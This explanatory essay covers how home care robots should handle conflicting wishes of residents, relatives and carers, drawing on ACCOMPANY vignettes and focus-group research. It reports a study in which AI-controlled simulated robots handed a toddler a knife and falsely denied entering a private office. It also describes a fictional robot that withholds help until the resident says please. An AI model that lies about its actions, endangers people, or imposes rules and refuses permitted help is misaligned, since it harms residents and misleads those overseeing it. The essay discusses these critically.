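# How care robots can learn a household's norms without overriding its residents

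## What home care robots do and why wishes about them conflict

A care robot helps an older or disabled person with daily life. It may remind them to take their tablets, carry a drink from the kitchen, steady them as they get out of a chair or call for help after a fall. In a private home, it works among the resident, who receives the care; informal carers, the relatives and friends who help without pay; and formal carers, the paid and trained care workers and clinicians who visit. These people often want different things from the robot.

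Louis, a 75-year-old with a weak leg, is a fictional character in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2016). Draper and Sorell created him for ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a robot companion for older people, and presented his story to focus groups of older people and carers. He is determined to stay in his own home. Two of his sons live in the same small town, and his daughters-in-law bring him food, help with the cleaning and do his laundry. His robot supports him when he gets up from his chair, and he can summon it when he falls, which happens about once a week. He can usually get up with its help, but recently he could not, and he lay on the floor in the cold for several hours, unable to reach the toilet. He developed a bladder infection and spent several days in bed while his daughters-in-law took turns staying with him. During that time they found out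 that he plays poker online in the evenings, through the robot's interface, and often loses.

They now want the robot to alert them as soon as Louis falls and to block the poker site. They have already taken away his walking sticks, so that he has to use a frame and is less likely to fall. Louis refuses both changes. He says that what he does with his money is up to him, and that he doesn't want people rushing round after every fall when he can usually get himself up.

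Both sides have a reasonable case. The daughters-in-law lost days of their own time to the long fall, so it is hard to call Louis's falls purely his own business. At one fall a week, though, the alert they want would go off about fifty times a year, mostly for falls he would have got over without them. Louis already uses the same robot to send blood pressure readings to his doctor, who sometimes adjusts his medication, but he objects to the daughters-in-law being told about his falls. His refusal can't simply be attributed to confusion, since ACCOMPANY designed its robot for people who are cognitively able, even if their memory is starting to decline. If the robot sent the alert anyway, or shut the site, that would be an override, meaning that a robot acts against a resident's current, expressed wish about the resident's own life.

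### The robots in homes at the end of 2026

The robots that people live with, or may soon live with, vary enormously in how much they can do without a person's help (their "robot independence", as distinct from the resident's own autonomy).

The simplest care robots sit on a table or in a lap. ElliQ, which New York State's Office for the Aging began giving to older people in 2022, is a tabletop device that starts conversations and gives reminders. Paro is a robotic seal that responds to stroking. Devices like these cannot fetch things or catch someone who falls, but they can still cause friction through what they bring up, how often, and whom they inform afterwards. Another of Draper and Sorell's invented residents, Marie, has leg ulcers and gets spoken prompts from her robot. She is grateful for the prompts about her antibiotics, but the ones about raising her leg irritate her because she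 hardly ever forgets and likes to get comfortable first.

Wheeled robots with an arm can also move things. Louis's robot is a Care-O-bot 3, built to work unaided in a home fitted with sensors. In Marie's story it can bring bottled water but not hot drinks. It helps Louis stand up, but this is an ability that the researchers projected for it. Other one-armed robots have since gone into real homes, including Stretch, which a household in New Hampshire tried. According to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University presented a study at a forum in Seoul in October 2026 in which a robot that helps people eat spent a month in a home.

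Humanoids, which have two arms and usually two legs, have attracted most of the money and publicity, and their abilities are changing fast. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96 per cent success. Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted or how many attempts it covered, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Brackets in a bin are also easier to handle than most objects in a house. With the preceding version of the model, a humanoid picked things up from a table 68.4 per cent of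 the time and from the floor 45.7 per cent of the time, and a robot hand managed a dustpan task in 32 per cent of attempts, by the company's own figures in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The new version raises success rates by 30 to 100 per cent over an earlier baseline, depending on the task. Even if the success rate for floor pick-ups doubled, about one in twelve would still fail, which matters to a man who has dropped his stick and should not bend for it.

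General-purpose language models can now control humanoid robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. The results were uneven in a way that is odd by human standards. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and never got any laundry into the washing machine. So for the time being Louis's daughters-in-law would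 still do the laundry, and would still have their reasons to care how the robot treats him.

These numbers will soon be out of date. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent over a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Robots remain slow, and most of the tasks set for real machines are still unsolved. Forecasts about household robots also have a poor record. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) recall a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Still, anyone designing a care robot now should probably assume that it will get much better at handling objects during its working life. That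 improvement won't settle the argument in Louis's house, because a more capable robot gives a family more to disagree about.

Improving a robot's physical skills doesn't improve its judgement. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version. When they controlled the robot, they often misread their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and in 62 of 100 runs Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rates don't show how often such failures would happen in a real home. They do give reason to doubt that a model's written answers about respecting a resident's privacy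 predict what the robot will do.

The resident is often not the person who buys the robot or sets it up. A son or daughter may buy a companion device as a present, or a care service or public body may supply one. The Korea Daily reports that South Korea's health and welfare ministry intends to move from pilot projects to supplying care robots, with public support through welfare equipment and vouchers. Google DeepMind has opened its new model only to companies that build robots, so much of a robot's behaviour will be fixed before it reaches a household. The developer, the manufacturer, the funder and a relative with the password may all have made decisions about the robot before anyone asks the resident what she would like.

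Their interests differ in predictable ways. Researchers at Kyung Hee University in Seoul, whose results appear in the same article, surveyed 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community and 115 nursing-home workers. The workers rated lifting and moving people as their heaviest burden and most wanted robots to help with it. Among the older people, 31.7 per cent worried about a robot touching their body, and 29.8 per cent worried that fewer people would visit them. The two groups live and work in different settings, so their answers don't directly conflict, but a robot that takes over lifting from a carer has to touch the person being lifted. The older people's own wishes also conflicted. The function they chose most often, though only about a third chose it, was a safety check during bathing and toilet use, when people usually most want privacy.

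### Preferences, routines and household norms

To fit into a home, a robot has to learn several kinds of facts, which are easy to confuse because they can all look the same through a camera.

A preference is what one person wants, whether or not anyone else expects it. For example, a resident may like her tea in the thin china cup when nobody else minds which cup she uses. A routine is what regularly happens in the home, which may not be what anyone wants. The curtains may open at half past seven because the formal carer arrives then, even though the resident might well have liked another hour in the dark. Regularity is therefore weak evidence that someone wants something. Louis falls about once a week, for example. A robot that arrived after his daughters-in-law had removed his walking sticks would see him use a frame every day and could easily conclude that he likes it.

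A household norm is a rule of behaviour that the members of a household expect each other, and the robot, to follow. For example, nobody opens the bedroom door without knocking. If a visitor walks straight in, the residents feel that he has done something wrong, whereas nobody feels that about the china cup. Programming a rule into the robot doesn't make it a household norm. In another of the ACCOMPANY stories, the robot withholds its help until Nina, who has become short-tempered since a stroke, says please and thank you. Nina finds this infuriating and insists on having the robot reprogrammed. Her daughter and her cleaners might be glad of more politeness, but Nina lives alone and rejects the rule, so the robot is enforcing somebody else's wish rather than a household norm.

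Adaptation, finally, is a lasting change in the robot's behaviour caused by what it has learned in one home. If the robot starts bringing Louis water at four o'clock because he has asked for it at four all month, it has adapted. It then acts on an assumption about him that it may never have told him. Obeying a request for water is not adaptation, and neither is maintenance, such as an update the manufacturer sends to every customer.

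Much work on robots and norms borrows its idea of a norm from social science, where one of the best-known definitions comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. She defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most people in their reference network, meaning the people who matter to them, follow it and think one ought to. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. Someone who queues because others do, and would frown at her if she didn't, is following a norm, but if she would queue even when everybody else pushed in, she is acting on a personal principle.

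This definition suits large groups better than households. In a crowd of a hundred, "most" leaves room for dozens of people who ignore the rule, and an observer can learn a lot from how the others treat them. In a couple, "most" means both people, so the norm ends if either one changes their mind. A couple's norms are also very hard to detect. Suppose a husband and wife both take their shoes off at the door. Each may do it because the other does and expects it, which would be a norm. Or they may both just like a clean carpet, in which case the robot is seeing two preferences that happen to coincide. To tell the difference, the robot would need to see whether either of them would carry on if the other stopped, and it might watch a settled couple for years without finding out. The definition barely applies to a person who lives alone. Louis has no housemates to share expectations with, only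 his own expectations of his visitors and his robot, which are very hard to tell from preferences.

Household norms should be tied to the members of one household, even though widening the reference network to everyone who regularly visits could rescue the definition. If the network included Louis and two daughters-in-law, "most people" in it would believe that the robot ought to report his falls. A robot that learned norms from the majority would then treat reporting as the custom of the house, even though the only person living there refuses it. Relatives who live elsewhere can have strong claims, and sometimes good ones, but outnumbering him doesn't make those claims the rules of his home.

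### What a wrong guess costs

Most of what a robot could learn in a home is minor, such as where the cups go. If it puts them on the wrong shelf, the resident notices the next time she wants tea and moves the cup, which takes about ten seconds. Anyone who uses the kitchen can reasonably teach the robot where cups belong. Even cup placement can matter, because a high shelf is a hazard for someone who is unsteady, but the robot can usually guess, get it wrong and try again.

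Deciding when to wake someone is more delicate. A formal carer may need the resident up by eight because another client is waiting, a daughter may think that long mornings in bed are bad for her mother, and the mother may want to sleep. Medication that has to be taken at a set hour complicates the decision further. A mistake does little harm on any one morning, but it is repeated every day. The resident is half asleep and in no state to correct a machine. After a few weeks she may stop trying, and the robot would then record a waking time that nobody disputes.

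The decision about whom to tell about a fall is among the hardest to reverse. A robot can put a cup back on its old shelf, but it cannot make the daughters-in-law forget that Louis fell, and they have acted on such knowledge before by taking away his sticks. Keeping quiet has also harmed him, leaving him on a cold floor for hours and with an infection. Since no setting is harmless, a designer cannot just tell the robot to do nothing when in doubt.

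A robot also has the fewest examples to learn from where mistakes matter most. In a year in a busy kitchen, it might watch people put cups away two thousand times. It would see 365 mornings, about fifty of Louis's falls, and perhaps one fall of the kind that frightened his family. A method that learns very well from plentiful, easily collected examples could therefore be excellent at handling crockery but close to guessing about the issue that divides the household, and everyone might trust it with the rest because it handles the crockery well. Which of these things may a robot learn at all, from whom should it learn them, and how would anyone know that it had learned them correctly?

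## Deciding whose wishes should prevail

Before a robot learns anything from the people around Louis, whoever sets it up has to decide whose wishes it will act on when they conflict. More data won't settle this question. After a year of recording falls and poker games, the robot might estimate very accurately what Louis wants and what his daughters-in-law want, but it still couldn't tell from those estimates whose wishes should prevail.

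Philosophers and care researchers have defended several answers. Most of them assume, as this section does, that the resident has decision-making capacity, meaning he can understand, weigh and communicate the decision. The law has its own tests for capacity, which matter at installation. For a resident like Louis, the answers overlap more than you would expect from their names, and they differ mainly over the fall alert.

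### Autonomy first

Before running their focus groups, Draper and Sorell drew up a framework of six values for ACCOMPANY's robot. Autonomy is being able to set one's own goals and choose the means to them. Independence is being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or money. Enablement is having, or regaining, the abilities and equipment to do so. Safety is being able to avoid pain and harm, and privacy is being able to live unobserved. Social connectedness is regular contact with friends and family, and safe access to strangers one might choose to meet.

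Autonomy and independence are easy to confuse. A man who freely chooses to be a sailor is autonomous, but he is not independent if he needs a shipping company to hire him. Louis, who relies on his daughters-in-law for food and clean shirts, is in a similar position.

When the values conflict, autonomy normally takes priority over the other five. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

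1. A competent adult may run his own life, which includes making mistakes and living with the results.
2. Being old, unsteady or a bit forgetful does not make someone unable to run his own life.
3. So a competent older adult has the same standing as a younger one, and anyone who wants to treat him differently has to show why.
4. A care robot should therefore follow the resident's choices rather than those of relatives or carers, unless serious harm would result.

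The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which it defends with a comparison. A middle-aged man may rely on his daughter to cook his meals, do his laundry and organise his life. She may disapprove of the company he keeps, but nobody thinks that doing his washing gives her a veto over it. If the main thing that changes between fifty and seventy-five is how well he can walk, it is hard to see why she would gain one.

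Some of the other values matter partly because they serve autonomy. Privacy lets a frail person find out, unobserved, what he can still manage, and plan around it. Contact with other people is usually good for him, but a robot that always encouraged it might only be letting in people who meddle.

Safety is harder to rank. The roboticists Noel and Amanda Sharkey imagined a user telling a lifting robot to drop him over the side of a high balcony. Nobody thinks the robot should comply, but this is weak evidence that safety outranks autonomy, because the robot would normally have no way of telling whether the request was competent, and a human helper who respected autonomy would refuse it too. Few decisions at home are like this one. If someone would rather be bruised for a week than stay in his chair or use a walking frame, other adults would normally leave that choice to him, and on this view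 he should be able to switch off the robot's reminders about the frame.

So Louis keeps his poker and gets his sticks back. The framework is less clear about the alert. It leaves a competent resident largely free to decide what counts as an emergency, as someone wearing a pendant alarm does, and puts the burden of proof on carers who want to know more. But a robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the resident's wishes, and the framework doesn't draw a line between tolerable harm and major harm. Louis might well call his long fall tolerable at 75, though the same fall at 90 could be far worse. An installer has to set the number of minutes before the alert goes out, and a ranking of values can't supply that number. The prevailing view in the focus groups was that the robot should call for help whatever the resident wished, and Draper and Sorell afterward conceded that safety may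 matter more than they had supposed.

Critics could also object that the framework is too individualistic, because it treats carers as a threat to the resident's autonomy and overlooks their work. Defenders can reply that ACCOMPANY's intended users are only moderately disabled, so their autonomy does not clash with heavy dependence. Louis looks like a counterexample, since he is only moderately disabled and his long fall still made a lot of work for his daughters-in-law.

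### Restricting a choice now to protect choices later

Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, drew on the same focus groups and allowed more interference. They conclude that carers may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term in order to protect it in the longer term. This is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. It is an unusual kind, because the good in question is the person's own freedom. The reasoning can be reconstructed as follows:

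1. Autonomy matters over the whole of the rest of someone's life, and today is only a small part of that.
2. Some of today's choices carry a serious risk of injury or loss that would leave the person with far fewer choices later.
3. A small restriction now would greatly reduce that risk.
4. So anyone who values the person's autonomy has a reason to impose the restriction.

If the robot called for help only when Louis was still on the floor after fifteen minutes, he would lose a little privacy on rare occasions. But a broken hip that nobody discovered until morning could leave him unable to live at home. Someone who puts autonomy first can't easily dismiss this argument, because it also appeals to autonomy.

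The argument would justify too many restrictions, because almost any restriction lowers some risk to later freedom. A determined relative could use it against stairs, whisky, hot drinks and going out in the frost. Limiting restrictions to the "short term" gives less protection than it seems to. Louis will probably be frailer at 76 than at 75, so the case for restricting him will grow stronger each year. If his family keeps renewing the restriction, he will never get the later autonomy it was meant to protect.

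As a safeguard, Jenkins and Draper propose that everyone should agree the terms of the robot's use in advance, and they suggest that the resident could revisit his decisions about his information at intervals. A restriction meant to protect the resident's later choices should meet further conditions. It must prevent a real loss of those choices, not just a relative's disapproval. It must preserve more freedom than it removes, and no milder measure should work nearly as well. It should also expire on a fixed date unless somebody, preferably somebody who gains nothing from it, makes the case for it again.

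Swapping Louis's sticks for a frame may well fail the condition that a restriction has to work. In Colorado State University's *Bubble wrap is not for people* (2024), the occupational therapist Anita Bundy points out that people who walk less find walking harder, so continuing to walk after a fall may bring longer-lasting benefits. If the frame keeps Louis walking, the swap could help him. If he finds it such a nuisance that he stays in his chair or walks with no aid, his family will have made him less steady. Nobody can tell which will happen without watching him for a few weeks, preferably with help from someone trained to judge.

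Blocking the poker site is also unjustified, unless Louis is losing enough to endanger his home. Even then, Draper and Sorell suggest a milder measure, which is to cap stakes at what the player can afford. An immediate alert after every fall is more than the purpose requires, because a delayed alert would still catch the falls that did harm by leaving the person on the floor for a long time. The delayed alert is justified, as long as it comes up for review.

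Jenkins and Draper are tougher on gambling. They call online gambling for leisure a relatively trivial interest and say it should give way if a carer might otherwise inherit a debt problem. But whether an interest is trivial depends on who is judging. Poker is one of the few things in Louis's day that he has chosen. He often loses, but nothing in his story suggests he is in debt.

Arguments for protection also tend to leave out the harm that protection does. The idea of "dignity of risk", which accounts for this harm, goes back to Perske's 1972 article *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the ordinary term of its time for people with intellectual disabilities. After visiting programmes in Denmark and Sweden, Perske argued that overprotection endangers people's dignity by keeping them from the normal risks of life. Family Advocacy, an Australian organisation, quotes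 him as writing that there can be "a dehumanising indignity in safety".

Researchers have since applied the idea to older people. *Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program*, on rural nursing homes, lists emotional, social and financial risks alongside physical ones, including loss of confidence, identity and income as well as injury. Louis's family have considered the falls and the money, but they don't seem to have considered how a man of 75 would feel on finding that somebody had taken his sticks away.

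Dignity of risk doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, but it does rule out treating the safest setting as if it had no drawbacks. People who design and install robots will probably be tempted to treat it that way. *Developing Dignity of Risk Education* (Murray, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 600 surveys from healthcare staff in Nova Scotia. Most knew little or nothing about the idea, though most thought it at least moderately important once they were introduced to it. The obstacles they named included a preoccupation with safety, paternalistic attitudes, ageism and fear of liability, which a robot manufacturer has at least as much reason to feel as a nurse does.

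### Care ethics and relational autonomy

Both arguments so far start with one person making choices that others respect or restrict. Care ethicists start with the fact that everyone depends on care at some point. For them, the moral question is how well people notice and meet one another's needs.

*Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* summarises the political theorist Joan Tronto's four stages of care, each with its own moral quality. Caring about someone means noticing a need, which takes attentiveness. Caring for them means accepting the task of meeting it, which takes responsibility. Care-giving is the work itself and takes competence. Care-receiving takes responsiveness, because the carer has to find out from the recipient whether the care helped.

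By these standards, the daughters-in-law do well at first, because they noticed Louis's troubles and took responsibility for his food, his washing and his days in bed. Their competence is more doubtful, since they changed a walking aid, apparently without professional advice. They do badly on responsiveness, because Louis has told them what he thinks of their plans and they are pressing on. Louis doesn't meet the standards perfectly either, since he says nothing about how the long fall affected everyone else. These standards describe the quarrel more fully than a ranking of values does, but they don't determine who should win.

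In *Designing Robots for Care*, the philosopher van Wynsberghe turns Tronto's scheme into a method for designing robots, which she calls care-centred value-sensitive design. Designers who use it consider values from the start instead of waiting to judge the finished machine. According to KIVI's *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, they describe the setting, the task, the people involved and the type of robot, and then ask how Tronto's four qualities appear in that task. The setting matters because privacy, for instance, may mean something different at home than on a hospital ward.

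One of her examples is a hypothetical robot that collects urine samples from children having chemotherapy. The job exposes nurses to toxic drugs that can pass through the skin, and they often have no time to put on protective clothing. The robot travels to the room by itself but doesn't enter the bathroom until a nurse has confirmed that she is there. It then returns to her, and she decides what happens to the sample. The robot does the dangerous part of the job, while a person stays in touch with the child and remains responsible for the test. A similar arrangement might suit Louis. After a long fall, the robot could call a person, who would ask him how he was and discuss whether anybody needed to come.

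Designers have little experience with the method. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports that its authors knew of no empirical study that had followed the method. In a Delft thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) tries to make it usable in robotics.

Care ethics also supports a relational view of autonomy, in which people form and exercise their choices through relationships that can support or stifle those choices. *Beyond individualism* argues that interdependence is central to autonomy because people develop their sense of self and their life plans in the company of others. A family's wishes can then be part of a resident's autonomy. If Louis agreed to the alert because he didn't want his sons to worry, his concern for them would still be his own reason for agreeing.

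Some people want their families even more involved. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review of earlier research, describes some residents who expected relatives to respect their decisions, some who shared the burden with relatives, and some who preferred to leave decisions to them entirely. These residents lived in institutions, but some people living at home presumably feel the same. If a woman has chosen to let her daughter decide, a robot that required the woman's own confirmation would impose an independence she didn't want.

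The same closeness gives a family power over an older relative. Wang, Tannou and colleagues (2023), in *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns*, point out that an older person's decision to accept home technology may come from persuasion, social pressure or coercion. They warn that focusing too much on the individual can crowd out decisions a household ought to make together, while focusing too much on relationships can obscure what the older person needs. The kind of influence also matters. Draper and Sorell observe that adults persuade one another by giving reasons, which the other person can accept or reject. A daughter-in-law who explains what a second long fall might do to Louis is persuading him, but if she takes away his sticks, she gives him no choice.

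Most defenders of relational autonomy don't think a loving family should be able to outvote the resident. *Relational autonomy*, a systematic review of ethical arguments about end-of-life care, found no agreed definition of the term, but most theorists gave the patient priority when patient and family disagreed. Writers who discussed relatives or staff trying to overrule a patient, even with the best intentions, treated it as unwarranted paternalism, pressure, coercion or manipulation. Relational theorists therefore mostly agree with those who put autonomy first on how to resolve an open conflict. They differ on what should happen before one, because the relational view gives everyone a reason to bring the family into the conversation while Louis is still making up his mind.

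### What an activity is for

Some of these disagreements persist because people have different ideas of what they are disagreeing about. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) distinguishes goal-directed activities, which are done for a result outside the activity, from practice-oriented ones, which are done largely for their own sake. Surgery is goal-directed because its point is a healthy patient. Spending an evening with friends is practice-oriented, so finishing it faster would not make it better. Most activities are a mixture, and people can truthfully describe the same one in different ways. Someone working a pump handle may be pumping water, doing his job and tapping out a rhythm all at once.

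Lifting a person out of bed can be described in two ways. As transport, it means moving someone safely from the bed to the wheelchair, which a robot may do better than a tired carer. It is also a time when carer and patient make eye contact and come to trust each other, and when the carer may notice that something is wrong. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe hold that both descriptions are legitimate. There may therefore be no further fact or argument that can settle a disagreement about how to lift someone, and in that case they would leave the choice to the older person.

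This argument is missing a premise. If nobody can show that either view of lifting is mistaken, that does not favour the resident's view over the carer's. The conclusion also requires that when argument cannot settle how others should handle a person's body, that person decides. Most people would probably accept this premise, but it is the autonomy argument applied to a narrower set of cases.

The approach is more useful for working out what a quarrel is about. Louis's family are right to be alarmed by his poker if he plays to make money, because he is bad at it. If he plays for enjoyment, his losses are what he pays for an evening's entertainment, and the only remaining worry is whether he can afford them. Louis and his family also see help after a fall differently. For Louis, it means getting upright, which the robot can usually manage. For his family, it may also be a chance to see whether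 he is hurt or confused, and to ask why he keeps falling. They would lose that chance if a robot quietly picked him up every week. He may decide to accept that loss, but somebody should tell him about it first.

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe set two limits on a resident's choice. In a nursing home, many people live and work under common rules, so staff can't always do what one resident prefers. The choice also has to be a real one. If care services save money by buying lifting robots and employing fewer people, a resident who wants a person to lift her may find that no one is available.

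### Deciding and carrying out

The ethicist Collopy, who wrote about autonomy in long-term care, distinguished being able to make a decision (decisional autonomy) from being able to carry it out (executional autonomy). Health Care Ethics USA uses the distinction to describe frail older people who are fully able to decide but can't act on their decisions unaided. Louis, for example, can decide to get out of a low chair but needs help to do it.

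Many residents may have less of this second kind of autonomy than of the first. Horowitz, Silverstone and Reinhardt (1991) studied older people and the relatives who cared for them, and found little evidence of significant conflict over autonomy. Both groups saw the older person's disability as the main obstacle to it. The study is old and did not involve robots, but it suggests that a robot that reliably fetches and lifts on request could do more for most people's autonomy than any rule about whose orders it takes.

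Louis's case also shows why control of the robot matters so much. Louis can decide to stand up, but the robot helps him do it. If his relatives can set the robot to refuse, they can stop him from acting on his decisions while leaving those decisions formally his, which is more or less what they did with the sticks. A rule that the robot must respect the resident's decisions therefore has to cover the help he needs to act and his freedom to decline help, which *Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care* also counts as part of autonomy, as well as stop the robot from contradicting him.

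### What carers can fairly claim

Louis also relies on other people to carry out his decision to live at home, and they have their own interests. Jenkins and Draper object to the assumption that whatever helps an older person also helps the carers. A robot that brings a man the whisky he wants may make more work for whoever looks after him later. Carers' interests also conflict with one another. A relative might pour the drink to get a quiet evening and leave the nurse to deal with the consequences. Jenkins and Draper argue that the older person's interests do not always come before the carers'.

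Draper and Sorell argue that residents have obligations too. Someone of any age who depends on other people's goodwill has a reason not to call on it unnecessarily, and the reason gets stronger as the dependence grows. This reason supports claims about the work of caring, such as lost days and broken nights, but not a claim to an inheritance. Draper and Sorell doubt that the goodwill behind informal care is compatible with restricting a parent's spending to preserve an inheritance.

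Carers are also entitled to stop helping. They are competent adults, so the first premise of the autonomy argument covers them as much as Louis. Losing their help can have severe consequences for a resident. *Transitional care decision-making through the eyes of older people and informal caregivers*, an interview study, quotes one person who had been determined not to enter a nursing home but eventually did: "I don't like it, but there is no other choice." Staying at home had become impossible for participants like this one because of their own decline and the limits of what their informal carers could do. A robot that always sided with the resident could hasten such a move by wearing out the carers who make living at home possible. This non-paternalistic argument is probably the best one for giving carers a say.

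A threat to withdraw help can also be a way of controlling someone. A reasonable test is whether meeting the carer's demand would reduce the burden she complains of. Suppose the daughters-in-law told Louis that they couldn't manage another week at his bedside, so he must either let the robot call somebody when he is stuck or pay for someone to look in. They would be stating a limit and offering him ways to live within it. If they said they would stop doing his laundry unless he stopped playing poker, they would be using his dependence to control something that takes up none of their time. The test also counts against demanding an immediate alert, since it would give them more to do. The person who answers a delayed alert doesn't have to be a relative.

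On balance, Louis should keep the poker, perhaps with a ceiling on his stakes, and he should choose between the frame and the sticks with professional advice. His family can fairly ask him to accept the delayed alert. If he refuses even that, limited paternalism would support overriding him, autonomy-first ethics probably would not except to prevent serious harm, and most relational theorists would keep trying to persuade him. The stronger case is for respecting his refusal, because he is competent and most of the harm would fall on him. His daughters-in-law can protect their time by saying plainly how much nursing they will do next time, without taking control of his robot.

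The balance of interests differs in other decisions. ACCOMPANY designed its robot for people living alone, so the last two rows of the table extend the positions to cases their authors mostly did not discuss.

| Kind of decision | Autonomy first | Limited paternalism | Care ethics and relational autonomy | Nature of activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns only the resident (poker he can afford) | The resident decides, short of serious harm. | The resident decides, unless a small, temporary restriction would save many later choices. | The resident decides, after hearing other people's reasons if he wants them. | The resident decides what the activity is for. |
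| Uses carers' time (help after a long fall) | The resident decides, and carers have to show why their claim should limit him. | Carers' serious interests can outweigh a resident's trivial ones. | Resident and carers work out what each of them can keep up. | The resident decides what kind of help he wants, but cannot oblige a particular person to give it. |
| Endangers others (disabling a smoke alarm in a block of flats) | The resident has no special freedom here, since a younger adult could not do it either. | Others may stop him, but for the neighbours' sake, so this is not paternalism. | Responsibility extends to the neighbours as well as the resident. | The resident's view of the activity does not settle the matter. |
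| Shared space (a camera in a couple's sitting room) | Both partners are competent adults with equal standing, so neither can decide alone. | Protecting one partner's later choices does not by itself justify recording the other. | The couple decide together, and others watch for one partner dominating. | Both views of the room may be legitimate, so the couple need a common rule. |

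## Finding out what residents, families and carers want

The arguments about Louis so far have come mostly from philosophers and care researchers. Draper and Sorell also recorded what people who give or receive care thought of his case. Their team ran 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK with 123 participants: 55 older people in nine groups, 30 informal carers in six and 38 formal carers in six (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*). The recruiters looked for older people who lived at home, received home care and had no cognitive decline (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016, *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*). Each group contained only one kind of participant, so nobody had to disagree with their own parent or carer in person.

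Louis's story was one of four. Another was about Marie, the woman with leg ulcers, who is 78 and lives alone. Moving about would help the ulcers heal, so several times a day the robot suggests a walk to the window. Marie ignores it, because walking is uncomfortable and she fears falling. She also has the robot bring her water, although her nurse wants her to go to the kitchen herself and let the robot carry the drink back. When the nurse asks whether she is moving more, Marie says she is.

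Frank is 89 and frail, and he prefers the robot to neighbours and carers, whom he finds interfering. About once a month he uses it to talk about fishing with a childhood friend, and he is cheerful for days afterwards. The friend is older than Frank and in poor health. Frank's daughter worries that the friend will die and leave her father with nobody to talk to about fishing. She wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum, but Frank says he is too old to make new friends.

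Nina is 70 and has a robot that insists on please and thank you. Since her stroke she has been so rude that two cleaners have refused to work for her, and her daughter dreads visiting. But she is usually polite to her friends, which makes it harder to blame the stroke for all of her rudeness.

### How the groups settled the disagreements

Most participants looked for an arrangement that both sides could accept. One older person suggested that Frank's daughter let him try the forum and back off if he didn't like it. A Dutch formal carer wanted Marie to be able to shift the robot's timetable a little, so that something set for six o'clock need not happen exactly then. To address the problem of hot drinks, another participant suggested giving the robot a small flask to carry. Designers can use suggestions like these directly because each one changes a setting without deciding who was right.

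Other participants reasoned from the robot's role. If it was a servant, it should do as Nina told it, however she asked. If it was a kind of nurse, it shouldn't help Louis gamble, because people don't expect a visiting nurse to suggest playing poker. But Jenkins and Draper noticed that participants tended to switch to whichever view of the robot best supported their intuitions about the case. Calling a robot an "assistant" or a "companion" therefore won't settle what it should do about Louis's falls. The label can still mislead a resident, who may not expect a "companion" to report to the nurse.

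The remaining approach was to appeal to a prior agreement. Some participants assumed that the resident had accepted the robot's duties before it arrived, although there is no such agreement in the stories, and they held her to it. An older Dutch participant said that Marie had chosen to have the robot in her house, so she had to accept what it did. Some informal carers thought that the robot could go to somebody else if the resident wouldn't cooperate, and one wanted residents to sign that they were accepting it instead of going into a care home. An older British participant held Marie to her agreement only on the assumption that she hadn't been forced to choose between the robot and a care home.

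These approaches can conflict even within one person's views. Bedaf and colleagues found that older participants wanted the resident always to control the robot, but also thought she should honour what she had agreed to, even when the robot seemed to nag. An installer who asked only whether the resident should be in charge would not learn about the second view.

### Where the groups differed

When no compromise was available, older participants tended to think that the resident's wish should prevail. Informal carers relied heavily on persuasion and expected to give in if it failed. Formal carers also accepted that they couldn't force anyone, but they conceded least. One British formal carer told an imaginary Louis that "the bottom line" was that he wasn't the only person involved, and that unless he let them know when he was on the floor, they could no longer support him at home. A Dutch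 formal carer thought that Louis's children could fairly say something similar about their own help. Some of this firmness comes from the job. A carer who spends longer than planned with one client arrives late at the next, and several formal carers thought they had to share out their time fairly.

Some individuals departed from these tendencies. The most underhand plan for Frank was for his daughter to pretend to press the wrong button, so that he would see the forum as if by chance. Draper and Sorell's text credits the plan to an informal carer, but the label on the quotation shows that it came from an older French participant, who added, "Sometimes you have to use fair means and foul to change people's minds".

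Participants sometimes sided with people outside their own group. Formal carers suspected Louis's family of protecting an inheritance, while some older participants defended his children, who might have to deal with his debts. The older groups were also the most willing to let the robot pass health information to professionals, though a few members objected strongly. Some formal carers worried that the robot would monitor them.

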